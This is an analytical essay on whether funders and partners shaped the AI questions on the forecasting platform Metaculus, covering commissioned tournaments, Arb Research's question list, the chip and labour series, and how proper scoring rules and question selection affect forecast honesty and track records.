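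The argument is sound, but it also supports much of the critics' case. If a question about AI in 2040 attracts forecasters only when somebody pays, funders will largely decide which of these questions get a proper answer, and they will choose the ones they care about. Somebody who wants a forecast about AI in benefit offices faces the same lack of traders and may have no philanthropy to fund the question.

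In its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving asks for forecasts that matter to many people and can guide action. By that standard, learning that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45% to 60% is not much use to most people, while a forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax could be. A question about AI in hiring could meet this standard as easily as one about AI and bioweapons, though the funder's stated interest in catastrophic risks would favour the bioweapons question.

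### Who has criticised Metaculus's own AI questions?

Little published criticism addresses particular Metaculus questions about AI, and most of what exists is not about sponsors. Narayanan and Kapoor make the clearest criticism, of a question on whether there would be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had given this a combined probability of 96%. Metaculus had defined parity by performance in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast under that definition, but thought the definition was "so watered down that it doesn't mean much for policy".

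Some critics blame weak definitions in AI questions on the need for a clear outcome, which pushes question writers towards narrow skills that are easy to test. They don't suggest that a funder asked for a weak definition. They would prefer forecasts about the labour market or military spending on AI, though they acknowledge that these are harder to define and measure.

Hickman, a technical product manager at Metaculus writing in a personal capacity, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Her main example was the community's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and rose to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is a good argument for tracking probabilities over time, but it doesn't answer the objection that passing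 exams is a poor sign of parity, because everyone can recognise an invasion.

Hickman also told readers who were especially optimistic or pessimistic about AI risk that something would surely make them reconsider, and that "odds are there's a Metaculus question for you!" This is a claim about the whole question set, which is the right sort of claim to test, but she gave no count to support it.

Two other critics question the usefulness of Metaculus. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* singles out the AI tournament that Open Philanthropy paid for and guesses that its forecasts will have no impact. In one round, most questions drew few or no comments, and forecasting well seemed largely a matter of extending trends. A forecaster at the Swift Centre, commenting on Abramovitch's post, liked Metaculus but thought it had received a lot of money and "not clearly changed much".

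### From a funder to a question set

To turn Raji's or Weiss-Blatt's complaint into a charge against Metaculus's AI questions, a critic would need evidence connecting Open Philanthropy's money to particular questions, such as a commissioned list, a job description or correspondence about a draft. Open Philanthropy's funding of the platform and its worry about catastrophe establish only a motive. The 2019 contract for AI forecasts is the most promising place to look for such evidence.

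A few questions traceable to a sponsor would not show that the whole set was skewed. To show that, somebody would have to sort all of Metaculus's AI questions by subject and compare them with the questions from before the large grants, the proposals that moderators turned down, or the AI questions on a platform with different sponsors. Even a skewed set could have other causes, such as the founders' interest in AI or Metaculus's standing rules on which questions to approve. A shift towards one funder's concerns soon after its grant, with no similar shift elsewhere, would be much harder to explain in those ways.

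The comparison also requires a standard for a fair set of questions, and the critics don't share one. Raji would presumably want more questions on bias and privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor want questions on economic and political effects. Sempere warns against relying too much on any named list of threats, since the real one may not be on it. A reviewer who counted questions without first choosing one of these standards could find bias in almost any set, or in none. No critic or defender discussed here has made such a count for Metaculus.

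## Do Metaculus's AI questions reflect its sponsors' priorities?

Between 2019 and 2026, outside organisations paid for, wrote or helped to choose several large sets of AI questions on Metaculus. Each set fits the interests of the organisation behind it, but those interests varied. The first questions Open Philanthropy paid for didn't mention catastrophe, although it is the funder that critics most often accuse of promoting fears of one.

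### The 2019 commission

The forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 became a public tournament, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which offered $43,500 in prizes for accuracy and $6,500 for essays. Metaculus planned about 90 questions in three rounds, with short, medium and long horizons, and ended up with 111.

Prieto sorts the questions into four groups. The first is about the best scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of machine learning. The second is about computing power, such as how much calculation a dollar buys on the best graphics chips, or the combined capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The third is about how many papers researchers would post in some branch of the field by a given date. The fourth is about economic measures, such as the stock-market value of certain technology companies. None of the groups covers extinction,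 weapons, loss of control, discrimination or privacy.

The subjects alone don't reveal the sponsor's motive, because the same list could suit an investor in chip companies or someone who fears a catastrophe and wants to know how long there is to prepare. Prieto, who worked for the funder, doubted that some of the indicators were very informative about AI. Supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Whoever chose these indicators seems to have wanted numbers that were easy to look up.

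The advisory board had a clearer link to AI safety than the questions did. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI, including Metaculus co-founder Max Wainwright, who researched safety there. A fourth, Owain Evans, worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The other two were a cognitive scientist and the manager of Stanford's AI Index, which tracks progress in AI. Metaculus had also run a smaller series of questions in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of its site, with some of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. It never published those questions on the main site, and Prieto doesn't say who paid for them.

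The tournament may have mattered most for Metaculus's track record. In the spring of 2023, Metaculus analysed all 152 of its resolved AI questions. By that June, 69 of the tournament's questions had resolved clearly. Unless the analysis excluded the tournament, roughly two fifths of the evidence on how well Metaculus's users forecast AI came from questions that a single funder had paid for.

### Open Philanthropy's list of AI safety questions

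Open Philanthropy's next commission is much closer to what the critics describe. The funder paid Arb Research, a small research consultancy, for a list of questions that would help it model future AI progress. Mathers, Leech, Yagudin and colleagues (2023) published the result as *AI safety forecasting questions*. Their colleagues on the paper included Nuño Sempere, who later warned about forecasting as propaganda.

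The list contains several hundred questions under 14 headings, each rated from one to three stars for importance. About 145 have three stars. Roughly 54 of these are about regulation and corporate governance, 25 about the speed of technical progress, and 20 about safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). The smaller headings include military uses, warning signs, the effects of deliberately slowing AI down, and the opinions of effective altruists.

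Many of the questions would be useful mainly to grantmakers. Dozens are about how much some probability would change for every million dollars spent. One is about how much the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 would fall if an effective altruist organisation spent $700 million lobbying the US government to ban training runs more than 100 times larger than GPT-4's. Nobody could ever resolve that question, but the answer would help a funder choose between grants.

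The funder's own theory of AI progress is in the list too. Fourteen questions ask for the right values of parameters in a report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. The calculation has three main parts:

- how many operations it would take to train such a system, for which Cotra weighs several competing hypotheses
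- how much money a developer would spend on a single training run in a given year
- how many operations a dollar would buy in that year

The computation a developer can afford is its spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. For example, if spending doubled and the price of computation halved every two years, the affordable amount would quadruple over the same period. Transformative AI becomes likely once that amount exceeds the computation required, which falls as algorithms improve.

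Forecasters who supplied these numbers would be filling in Open Philanthropy's model, and a reader who thinks computation is the wrong thing to measure would have little to say. Two of the fourteen questions allow for the model being badly wrong, because they are about the chance that the true requirement is higher than all of Cotra's hypotheses. Mathers and colleagues gave those two questions two stars and the other twelve one star. A footnote says that its author couldn't easily find out what the parameters were, and doubted that forecasters could "without a lot of work".

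Other questions draw on the same set of ideas. Several are about the gap between a benchmark result and the arrival of "PASTA", Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that can automate scientific and technological progress.

### What cuts the other way

Mathers and colleagues allowed for slow or uneven progress. They asked whether progress on two benchmarks would stall for at least four years, whether the price of computing would fall more slowly, and whether submissions to a leading conference would drop enough to suggest an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply. They also warned that GPT-4's benchmark scores might mean little if its developers had trained it on the test questions, and linked to a well-known sceptical blog on the point.

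One heading covers the risk that effective altruists and others worried about AI "get things wrong". Its questions include a three-star one on whether safety researchers would judge Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI harmful overall, and another on how much extra investment in AI the movement has caused by talking about it. Funders don't usually pay for questions that could embarrass them.

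Still, nearly all the mistakes under this heading are ways in which worried people might bring the danger closer, by funding the wrong company or by making powerful AI sound attractive. None is about whether they exaggerate the danger. The question a sceptic would most want asked, whether human-level AI will prove impossible to build this century, is elsewhere in the list and has one star.

Mathers and colleagues also gave little space to present harms. No three-star question is specifically about discrimination, privacy or copyright. Three questions with fewer stars are about copyright: whether US law will declare that training on copyrighted text is not fair use, how much $85 million of lobbying would raise the chance of such a law, and how much the law would reduce the risk of AI takeover. A one-star question is about a scandal over facial recognition. Another, on whether leading labs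 will employ someone to make their hiring more inclusive, has a note saying that it "feels a bit distracting".

Labour is the main exception. The list covers job openings for translators, radiographers, call-handlers, warehouse staff and social carers, as well as wages' share of national income and the median American's income if AI takes over nearly all work. Most of these measure how capable AI has become, though the question on median income is explicitly about people whom automation leaves poor and powerless.

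### From the list to the site

Mathers and colleagues thought about 75 of the three-star questions were good material for a forecasting tournament, and about 40 of those were about regulation and corporate governance. If there was room on only one platform, they recommended Manifold, because Metaculus's earlier AI tournament had seen only "bounded success". Metaculus still used the list for a series it launched in January 2024. According to Metaculus's *Future of AI* (2024), the series mostly builds on Arb's questions and covers topics including the most advanced models, labs' safety teams and the EU AI Act. The introduction credits Arb and links to its list, but doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy paid for the list.

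By mid-2026 the series had 20 questions. Several questions on the site are so close to items in Arb's list that they almost certainly come from it.

| Arb Research's question | Stars | Metaculus's question |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US and China sign an AI treaty designed to stop a dangerous arms race? | 3 | Will they sign one that controls or monitors AI development? |
| Will OpenAI or DeepMind announce a safety pause in large training runs by the end of 2026? | 3 | Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announce one before 2026? |
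| How many winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, will spend a year trying AI safety research? | 3 | Will any of them do so? |
| Will a State of the Union address mention AI takeover as a concern? | 3 | Will one mention existential risk from AI? |
| Will any leading lab have no safety team? | 3 | Much the same |
| How many new labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding, by 2035? | 1 | The same, before 2030 |
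| Will OpenAI act on its promise to cooperate with a rival close to building AGI? | 1 | Much the same |

The change to the treaty question is the most revealing. Arb's wording assumes that the two countries are in a dangerous arms race and that the treaty is meant to end it. The version listed beside Metaculus's *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) drops both assumptions. Somebody removed the slant before publication, which is what Metaculus's rules on neutral wording are supposed to achieve, but the subject is still the one Open Philanthropy's contractor chose.

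The State of the Union question shows how the choice of subject can reflect a point of view. In Arb's version, the answer would be "no" if the president discussed only AI ethics or job losses, even at length. The published title refers to existential risk, so the question appears to keep that distinction.

Few people forecast on these questions. Metaculus's *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* drew 81 forecasters, who put the chance at 4%. *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI safety research* drew 29, who put the chance of it happening before 2030 at 90% after New Scientist reported in August 2026 that a Fields medalist had decided to work on AI. A question about labs without a safety team drew 41, and Metaculus has resolved the 2026 part of it as "yes".

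Six of the seven questions in the table are about safety or AI policy. Seven questions are too few to describe the whole series, but they suggest that Metaculus took more from the list's sections on safety and governance than from its long section on technical progress. Metaculus would have had reason to do this even without pressure from the funder, since it already had plenty of questions on benchmarks.

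### Chinese chips

In December 2023 Metaculus opened a tournament for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* describes as a think tank that works to reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems. IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald wrote the questions. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) lists 27 of them and says the forecasts would support the institute's research and ultimately help make US policy more effective. The tournament had no prize money, and Metaculus doesn't say whether IAPS paid a fee, so IAPS may have chosen the questions without paying.

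Most of the questions Metaculus used to advertise the tournament, and others on the same subject, are about industry and trade. They cover Nvidia's revenue from China, whether a Chinese chip factory will win a fifth of the world market, whether big cloud companies will buy Chinese-made chips, and whether smugglers will bring restricted chips in through particular countries. A second round in January 2024 covered China's AI capabilities more broadly. A trade economist might want the answers to almost any of these questions.

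Semiconductors matter to IAPS because they limit who can train the most powerful AI systems, and export controls are one of the few ways a government can affect that. A think tank interested in job losses or police surveillance would be unlikely to commission 27 questions about them. IAPS's concern about advanced AI determined the topic, but the individual questions don't mention it. A reviewer who searched Metaculus for words like "extinction" or "takeover" would therefore count this tournament as neutral, and would probably miss the best-documented case of an outside organisation writing a set of AI questions.

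### AGI and jobs, 2024 to 2026

The more recent series vary in who chose the questions. For an index of how ready the world is for AGI, Metaculus used suggestions from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference held in November 2024. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before it did. According to Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, they then discussed the suggestions and narrowed them down to eight. Someone who thinks AGI is a confused idea would have had to accept that premise to take part. The index also covers more than preventing disaster, since Metaculus is adding a question about a treaty to share AI's benefits.

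Another series, which had 16 questions by mid-2026, tests *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems start to automate AI research in 2027 and the US and China race to superintelligence. The scenario's authors gave Metaculus their views on the questions. It is reasonable to consult them about what would count as the scenario coming true, but the questions inevitably follow the story they chose to tell. Metaculus also invited users to suggest questions on parts of the scenario it had missed.

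Metaculus's largest recent set of AI questions is about jobs. *Labor Automation Tournament* (2026) announced 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes. Metaculus launched the accompanying website in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The questions cover employment in particular occupations, wages, the use of AI at work, education and the wider economy. For example, forecasters can predict the unemployment rate among new graduates in 2035, or the change in the number of registered nurses.

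Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* explains its choice of questions in more detail than Metaculus did for any earlier set. Metaculus picked occupations from a government dataset of 830, looking for a mix of jobs that researchers consider more and less exposed to AI, jobs that had been in the news, and jobs that employ many people. The hub also thanks 33 people for their input, including staff of the Charles Koch Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, who would disagree on many issues, and a few people from organisations that work on risks from advanced AI. One adviser came from each of the project's two philanthropic partners.

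The partners may have influenced the hub's details as well as its subject. The hub has a separate set of forecasts for Washington state, which Metaculus justifies by the state's technology and aerospace industries. The Schultz Family Foundation has long been based in Seattle. That could easily be a coincidence, and Metaculus's reason is a good one, but a partner might influence a choice like this without anybody finding it improper.

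The tournament has more than four times as many questions as the Future of AI series, and its subject, jobs, is very different from the catastrophes that Open Philanthropy's critics have in mind. The tournament is good evidence that Metaculus will write about other effects of AI when a partner wants it to. It also supports the critics' more general point, because the subject again matches the partners' interests.

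### What is missing

Metaculus groups many of its AI questions into series. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed 13 series that were clearly about AI.

| Subject | Series | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | AI Demonstrations (71), AI Technical Benchmarks (62), AI Training and Compute (22), Epoch AI Robotics (10) | 165 |
| Safety, AGI and its effects | AI Safety (48), Five Years After AGI (31), Future of AI (20), AI 2027 (16), Conditional Trees: AI Risk (9), Situational Awareness (4) | 128 |
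| Business | Business of AI (63) | 63 |
| China | AI in China (39) | 39 |
| General | Understanding AI With Timothy B. Lee (7) | 7 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because a question can belong to more than one series and many belong to none. For example, chip questions from the IAPS tournament also appear under AI in China. The table leaves out tournaments, including the one on jobs.

Technical progress is the largest subject, ahead of safety and AGI. Some of the series in the second row are also less gloomy than their titles suggest. *Five Years After AGI* includes questions on extreme poverty, economic growth and inequality in the US. *AI Safety* describes its subject as near-term, real-world risks and progress in reducing them, which could include both a biased medical system and a system that escapes its developers' control.

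No series is devoted to discrimination, privacy, copyright, policing or the use of AI in public services. Metaculus may well have individual questions on some of these subjects, perhaps within the AI Safety series, that the series titles don't reveal. But neither Metaculus nor any sponsor or partner has gathered enough questions on any of them to make a series.

Besides any influence from funders, Metaculus's preference for outcomes that are quick to check also discourages questions on some of these harms. That preference can't fully explain the gap, because copyright lawsuits, fines from privacy regulators and city votes to ban facial recognition all have clear results, and a competent question writer could write 20 such questions in a week. The gap probably depends more on what question writers and their sponsors find interesting than on what they can resolve.

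### What users ask when nobody pays them

The most popular questions written by unpaid users focus on transformative AI at least as much as the commissioned ones do. If user questions were mostly about privacy and discrimination while the sponsored ones were about catastrophe, it would be easy to blame the sponsors for the difference.

The two best-known AI questions on Metaculus, both from 2020, are about when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system and when someone will announce a fully general one. Matthew Barnett drafted the question about fully general AI, and other users commented on it before it opened. Anthony Aguirre, a Metaculus founder, appears to have written the one about weakly general AI. Neither question is known to have been commissioned, and both predate Open Philanthropy's large grants. In 2026, Metaculus showed about 1,700 forecasters on the weakly general question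 and 1,900 on the fully general one, compared with between 38 and 70 on the IAPS questions in the same listing.

Questions about AI catastrophe are older still. Metaculus's Ragnarök series dates to about 2018, before the earliest documented grant. In that series, 468 people have forecast whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and 329 have forecast whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. The questions Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 were all much less alarming.

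Questions that users collect themselves follow the same pattern. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a community page on Metaculus, collects questions on the arrival of superintelligence, human extinction, US-China treaties, and whether governments would respond adequately if AI killed more than a million people.

Other unpaid questions are more modest, such as qumeric's about the programming olympiad. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who could propose anything, suggested every question in its 2026 contest with Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* lists the subjects as US politics, AI, international affairs and culture, so AI was only one of four. These readers are not a random sample of the public, though, because many of them share the interests of effective altruists. The blog also offered prizes for the best suggestions.

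So sponsors don't seem to have introduced the topics of AGI or catastrophe to Metaculus. Their questions are more detailed and closer to policy than those users write. While a user curious about AGI writes one question about when it will arrive, a sponsor pays for or supplies a few dozen on export controls, safety teams or the employment of nurses. Few people forecast on these, but someone in government or at a foundation might find the answers useful.

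### Did funders shape the community or choose it?

Philanthropies worried about AI may have found a community that already shared their worries and paid it to grow. The dates fit this explanation well. Aguirre had AI in mind when he helped found Metaculus in 2015, and its users were forecasting AI catastrophes and the arrival of AGI before Open Philanthropy's first multimillion-dollar grant in 2022.

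The funder also took ideas from users. At least ten questions in Arb's list build on one of Metaculus's AGI questions, for example by asking how much time will pass between a system meeting that question's definition and the automation of half of all labour. Open Philanthropy paid for these questions, but Metaculus users had written the definition without pay. Participants in the AGI readiness workshop also relied on a Metaculus definition.

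A second possibility is that the money changed what Metaculus asked. It certainly did for some questions. A few of Arb's three-star items appeared on the site within months with their central ideas intact, and Grunewald's chip questions would not have existed in that form without IAPS. However, commissioning a question doesn't always add a new subject. Metaculus notes that some questions in the Future of AI series were already on the site and happened to match items on Arb's list, so somebody had thought of those subjects without being commissioned. Metaculus doesn't say how many there were, and that number would be one of the few direct clues to what it would have asked without the money.

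The two possibilities can both be true, and the second could follow from the first. Suppose a funder chooses a platform because its users already care about AGI. The grant pays for staff, tournaments and publicity, which attract more people who care about AGI, and they write more questions about it. After a few years, most of the questions would come from unpaid volunteers and could not be individually traced to the funder, even though the grant had contributed a lot to the growth in AGI questions. This is plausible for Metaculus, but there is no evidence that it happened.

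There is no record of what Metaculus would have asked without its sponsors. Comparing its questions from before and after the $5.5 million grant arrived in May 2022 would not isolate the grant's effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later and interest in AI rose almost everywhere. Any platform would have added AI questions in 2023, with or without a grant.

A better test would compare the subjects of sponsored and unpaid AI questions, rather than the number of questions. ChatGPT gave people reasons to wonder about cheating in schools, copyright, misinformation and jobs as well as extinction. If unpaid users started asking about all of these while the sponsored series kept to safety and advanced AI, the sponsors would probably account for some of the difference. If the unpaid questions were just as narrow, it would seem more likely that the funders had found a community that already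 shared their interests. The comparison would require knowing who wrote each AI question, when they wrote it, and who, if anyone, paid for it.

The jobs tournament is the closest thing so far to an experiment on sponsor influence. Metaculus had long had questions about automation, and Arb's list included dozens more in 2023. But Metaculus built a tournament of 93 questions only in 2026, with two philanthropies interested in work. The new partners are the most obvious change, since the forecasters, the website and the staff's interest in AI were all there before. They were not the only cause, though, because public worry about AI and employment was also growing by then.

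## Does neutral scoring answer the charge of bias?

Metaculus scores a commissioned question with the same formula as any other, so a forecaster who skews an answer to please or spite the sponsor should expect a worse score. This is the best defence of sponsored forecasting, and the mathematics behind it is sound. But most critics object to which questions are asked, and the scoring formula doesn't address that.

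### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The simplest rule would give forecasters the probability they had assigned to what happened, so a forecast of 80% would score 0.8 if the event occurred and 0.2 if it didn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show that this rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance would average 0.72 by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

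Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus bases all its scores on one such rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0 and anything less is negative. A forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it doesn't.

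Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports probability q. They expect to score ln q with probability p, and ln(1−q) with probability 1−p. Their expected score is therefore:

p·ln q + (1−p)·ln(1−q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1−p)/(1−q). It is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest at q = p, whoever paid for the question. If a sponsor paid to make one question count double, every term would double and the best answer would still be p.

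The Brier score is another common proper rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. The expected loss is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which rearranges to:

(q−p)² + p(1−p)

The first part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. The second part comes from the question's uncertainty, and the forecaster's report cannot reduce it.

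The penalty for a small lie is modest. Somebody who believes 10% and reports 20% adds 0.01 to their expected Brier loss. On Metaculus's Baseline score, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100, the same lie lowers the expected score by about five points. A committed campaigner might accept that. But the community prediction is a median, so one person's exaggeration barely moves it. A group could shift the median on a question with only 29 forecasters, like the one about Fields medallists, but nobody is known to have tried.

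Questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" need an extra safeguard because they can only resolve early if the answer is yes. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If it stopped averaging on the day the event happened, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, and the published forecasts would make early breakthroughs look more likely than forecasters believed. Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day between the event and the scheduled closing date as zero.

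Prizes complicate the guarantee. In tournaments Metaculus uses the Peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else's on the same question. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, which rewards taking risks. A sure total of 100 becomes 10,000 when squared, while an even chance of 0 or 200 becomes 20,000 on average. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. AI questions are probably less independent than most, since one strong new model can settle several at once. A forecaster who wanted the money might therefore do best by betting on fast progress across all the questions, or on slow progress across all of them. Since the bet could go either way, the distortion wouldn't reliably help any particular sponsor.

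Honest forecasters can also all be wrong in the same direction. Metaculus explains in its general FAQ that individual errors tend to balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". If people who worry about AI are more likely to join, their honest forecasts will reflect that worry, and so will the community prediction. They will lose points if they are wrong, but only on questions that resolve.

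### Two honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has an 80% chance of reaching an easy milestone by 2030, such as a top mark in a set of university exams, and a 15% chance of reaching a hard one, such as running a research laboratory for a year without human help. If the forecaster reports those probabilities, the expected Brier losses are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and no other answers would make them lower.

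A sponsor who publishes only the first question can announce that forecasters expect a major advance in AI by 2030, and a sponsor who publishes only the second can announce that they don't. The forecaster was honest both times, and Metaculus would have scored both answers correctly. But unpublished questions aren't scored, so readers can't tell from the scores that half of the forecaster's view is missing. Publishing a hundred questions instead of one doesn't solve the problem if someone chose them all with the same preference.

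*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains a real set of forecasts with this structure. In each of five subjects, including mathematics and video, the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Someone could present this forecaster as a firm believer in rapid progress by quoting only the five easier tasks, or as a sceptic by quoting only the harder ones.

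### How the choice of questions changes a track record

A forecasting platform's record, which its defenders often cite, depends partly on what the platform asked. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier loss of p(1−p) on a question with probability p, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A platform can therefore lower its average loss by asking questions with more obvious answers. The hard milestone in the example above has the lower expected loss, so a platform that published only far-fetched questions about AI would appear more accurate than one that asked about milestones that could go either way.

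A forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can get a respectable score if most questions resolve the same way. Metaculus reports that 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve as "no". Someone who gave every question on that feed a 30% chance of "yes" would average 0.21, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

Numerical questions have a similar weakness, because the person who sets the range can raise a forecast's score by widening the range, even though the forecast is no better informed. Metaculus compares a numerical forecast with "chance", meaning an even spread of probability over the range the question allows. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the answer lies between 40 and 60, but has no idea where. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100, their forecast is five times as concentrated as an even spread. If it allows answers from 0 to 1,000, the same forecast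 is 50 times as concentrated, and it beats chance by much more.

Metaculus explains that its Peer score accounts for question difficulty when ranking individuals, because it compares people who answered the same question. The score doesn't help compare platforms, or sponsored questions with unsponsored ones, unless people forecast on both sets of questions under similar conditions.

The mix of questions can also change who comes out ahead. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses both questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and questions taken from platforms including Metaculus. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026, but that none ranked above them on the platform questions until later.

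Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has an obvious interest in this contest. It complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term and rich in data, which suited AI. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it described getting the questions right as "the part no leaderboard measures". Despite the company's interest, the point is correct, and it applies to Metaculus's leaderboards as well.

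### Questions that nobody scores

Metaculus doesn't score questions that it annuls or resolves as ambiguous. It says that good questions are harder to write about events further in the future, so questions about the distant events that safety-oriented philanthropies care about most are likely to go unscored most often.

An organisation can sometimes make a forecast about itself impossible to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in four areas. Three of the ratings rose. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that the fourth, for persuasion, would go from medium to high, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so that forecast can't be scored.

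Annulment can also undermine honest scoring. If a question can resolve as "yes" but nobody could ever establish that the answer was "no", Metaculus would have to annul it rather than resolve it as "no". A forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is p and forecasts q then has an expected score of only p·ln q, so the best forecast is as close to 100% as Metaculus allows, whatever the forecaster believes. "Has any AI secretly deceived its developers?" could easily become such a question. Metaculus recognises the problem and treats it as a reason to annul the question however events turn out, which removes the bad incentive but leaves the forecasts unscored.

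Metaculus scores only one question in each conditional pair. It might ask how likely an AI disaster is if two countries sign a treaty, and how likely it is if they don't. Once it is clear whether there is a treaty, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition was not met. A funder deciding whether to campaign for the treaty would want to know the difference between the two probabilities, but could check only one of them. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first on his list of skills that AI forecasters still have to demonstrate.

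Forecasts on very long-range questions will be scored too late to help anyone decide whether to trust them. In March 2023 Metaculus had only eight questions on which anyone could check a forecast made five years before the outcome. Forecasters who call human extinction unlikely could never lose points for it, because nobody would be left if they were wrong. Feedback on track records improves short-term forecasts, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending such methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

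The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had the same gap. Each round included long-range questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid out the prizes. Metaculus told entrants that these questions "might be the most important to answer" for understanding the future of AI, but that their accuracy on them would not affect their score or ranking. Entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize, so someone who cared only about the money could have entered any forecast.

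Metaculus did give people some reason to take the long-range questions seriously. It promised to keep tracking everyone's accuracy on them and planned to use the forecasts in an essay competition about AI's long-term future. Most entrants probably answered in good faith. But the incentive was weakest for the forecasts that Metaculus thought might matter most, which are also the ones a funder planning for the distant future would most want.

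### The record on AI questions

Prieto cites an analysis of Metaculus's AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to advance too quickly. It started with 259 questions, of which 64 had resolved. In 41 of those, forecasters estimated the probability that some development would happen by a deadline. Their probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did.

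If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. But AI questions tend to have correlated outcomes, so the real chance was higher. Of another 16 questions with numerical answers, eight pointed to faster or less safe progress than expected and eight to the opposite. Only two of the 16 answers fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have been. The forecasters were overconfident, and perhaps slightly too excited about AI.

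Metaculus (2023) analysed its own record that May, in reply to a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were close to chance. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numerical or date answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Another Metaculus forecast, since retired, gave more weight to people with good records and scored 0.182.

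For the other 88 questions, Metaculus used a measure that works like an average of Brier scores on the yes-or-no question "Will the answer be below this?", asked at every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the range. This is a much clearer improvement over chance than 0.207 against 0.25.

Metaculus had a good reply to the claim that 0.207 was close to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than that on questions with a true probability between 30% and 70%. Its researchers also simulated 64 questions, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were either poor or especially good, because it depends so heavily on which 64 questions Metaculus had asked.

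### What Open Philanthropy got for its money

Prieto analysed the 69 questions from the commissioned tournament that had resolved clearly by June 2023 to see whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress. For each question, he looked at where the true answer fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters have no bias in either direction, true answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of an uneven spread.

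The results differed by category. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but that could easily have been chance. The lack of an overall tilt therefore depended partly on the mix of questions. Prieto would probably have found that Metaculus underestimated AI if the tournament had contained mostly benchmark questions, and the reverse if it had contained mostly questions about supercomputers and papers. The people who chose the questions thus also affected what anyone could later conclude about the tournament's bias.

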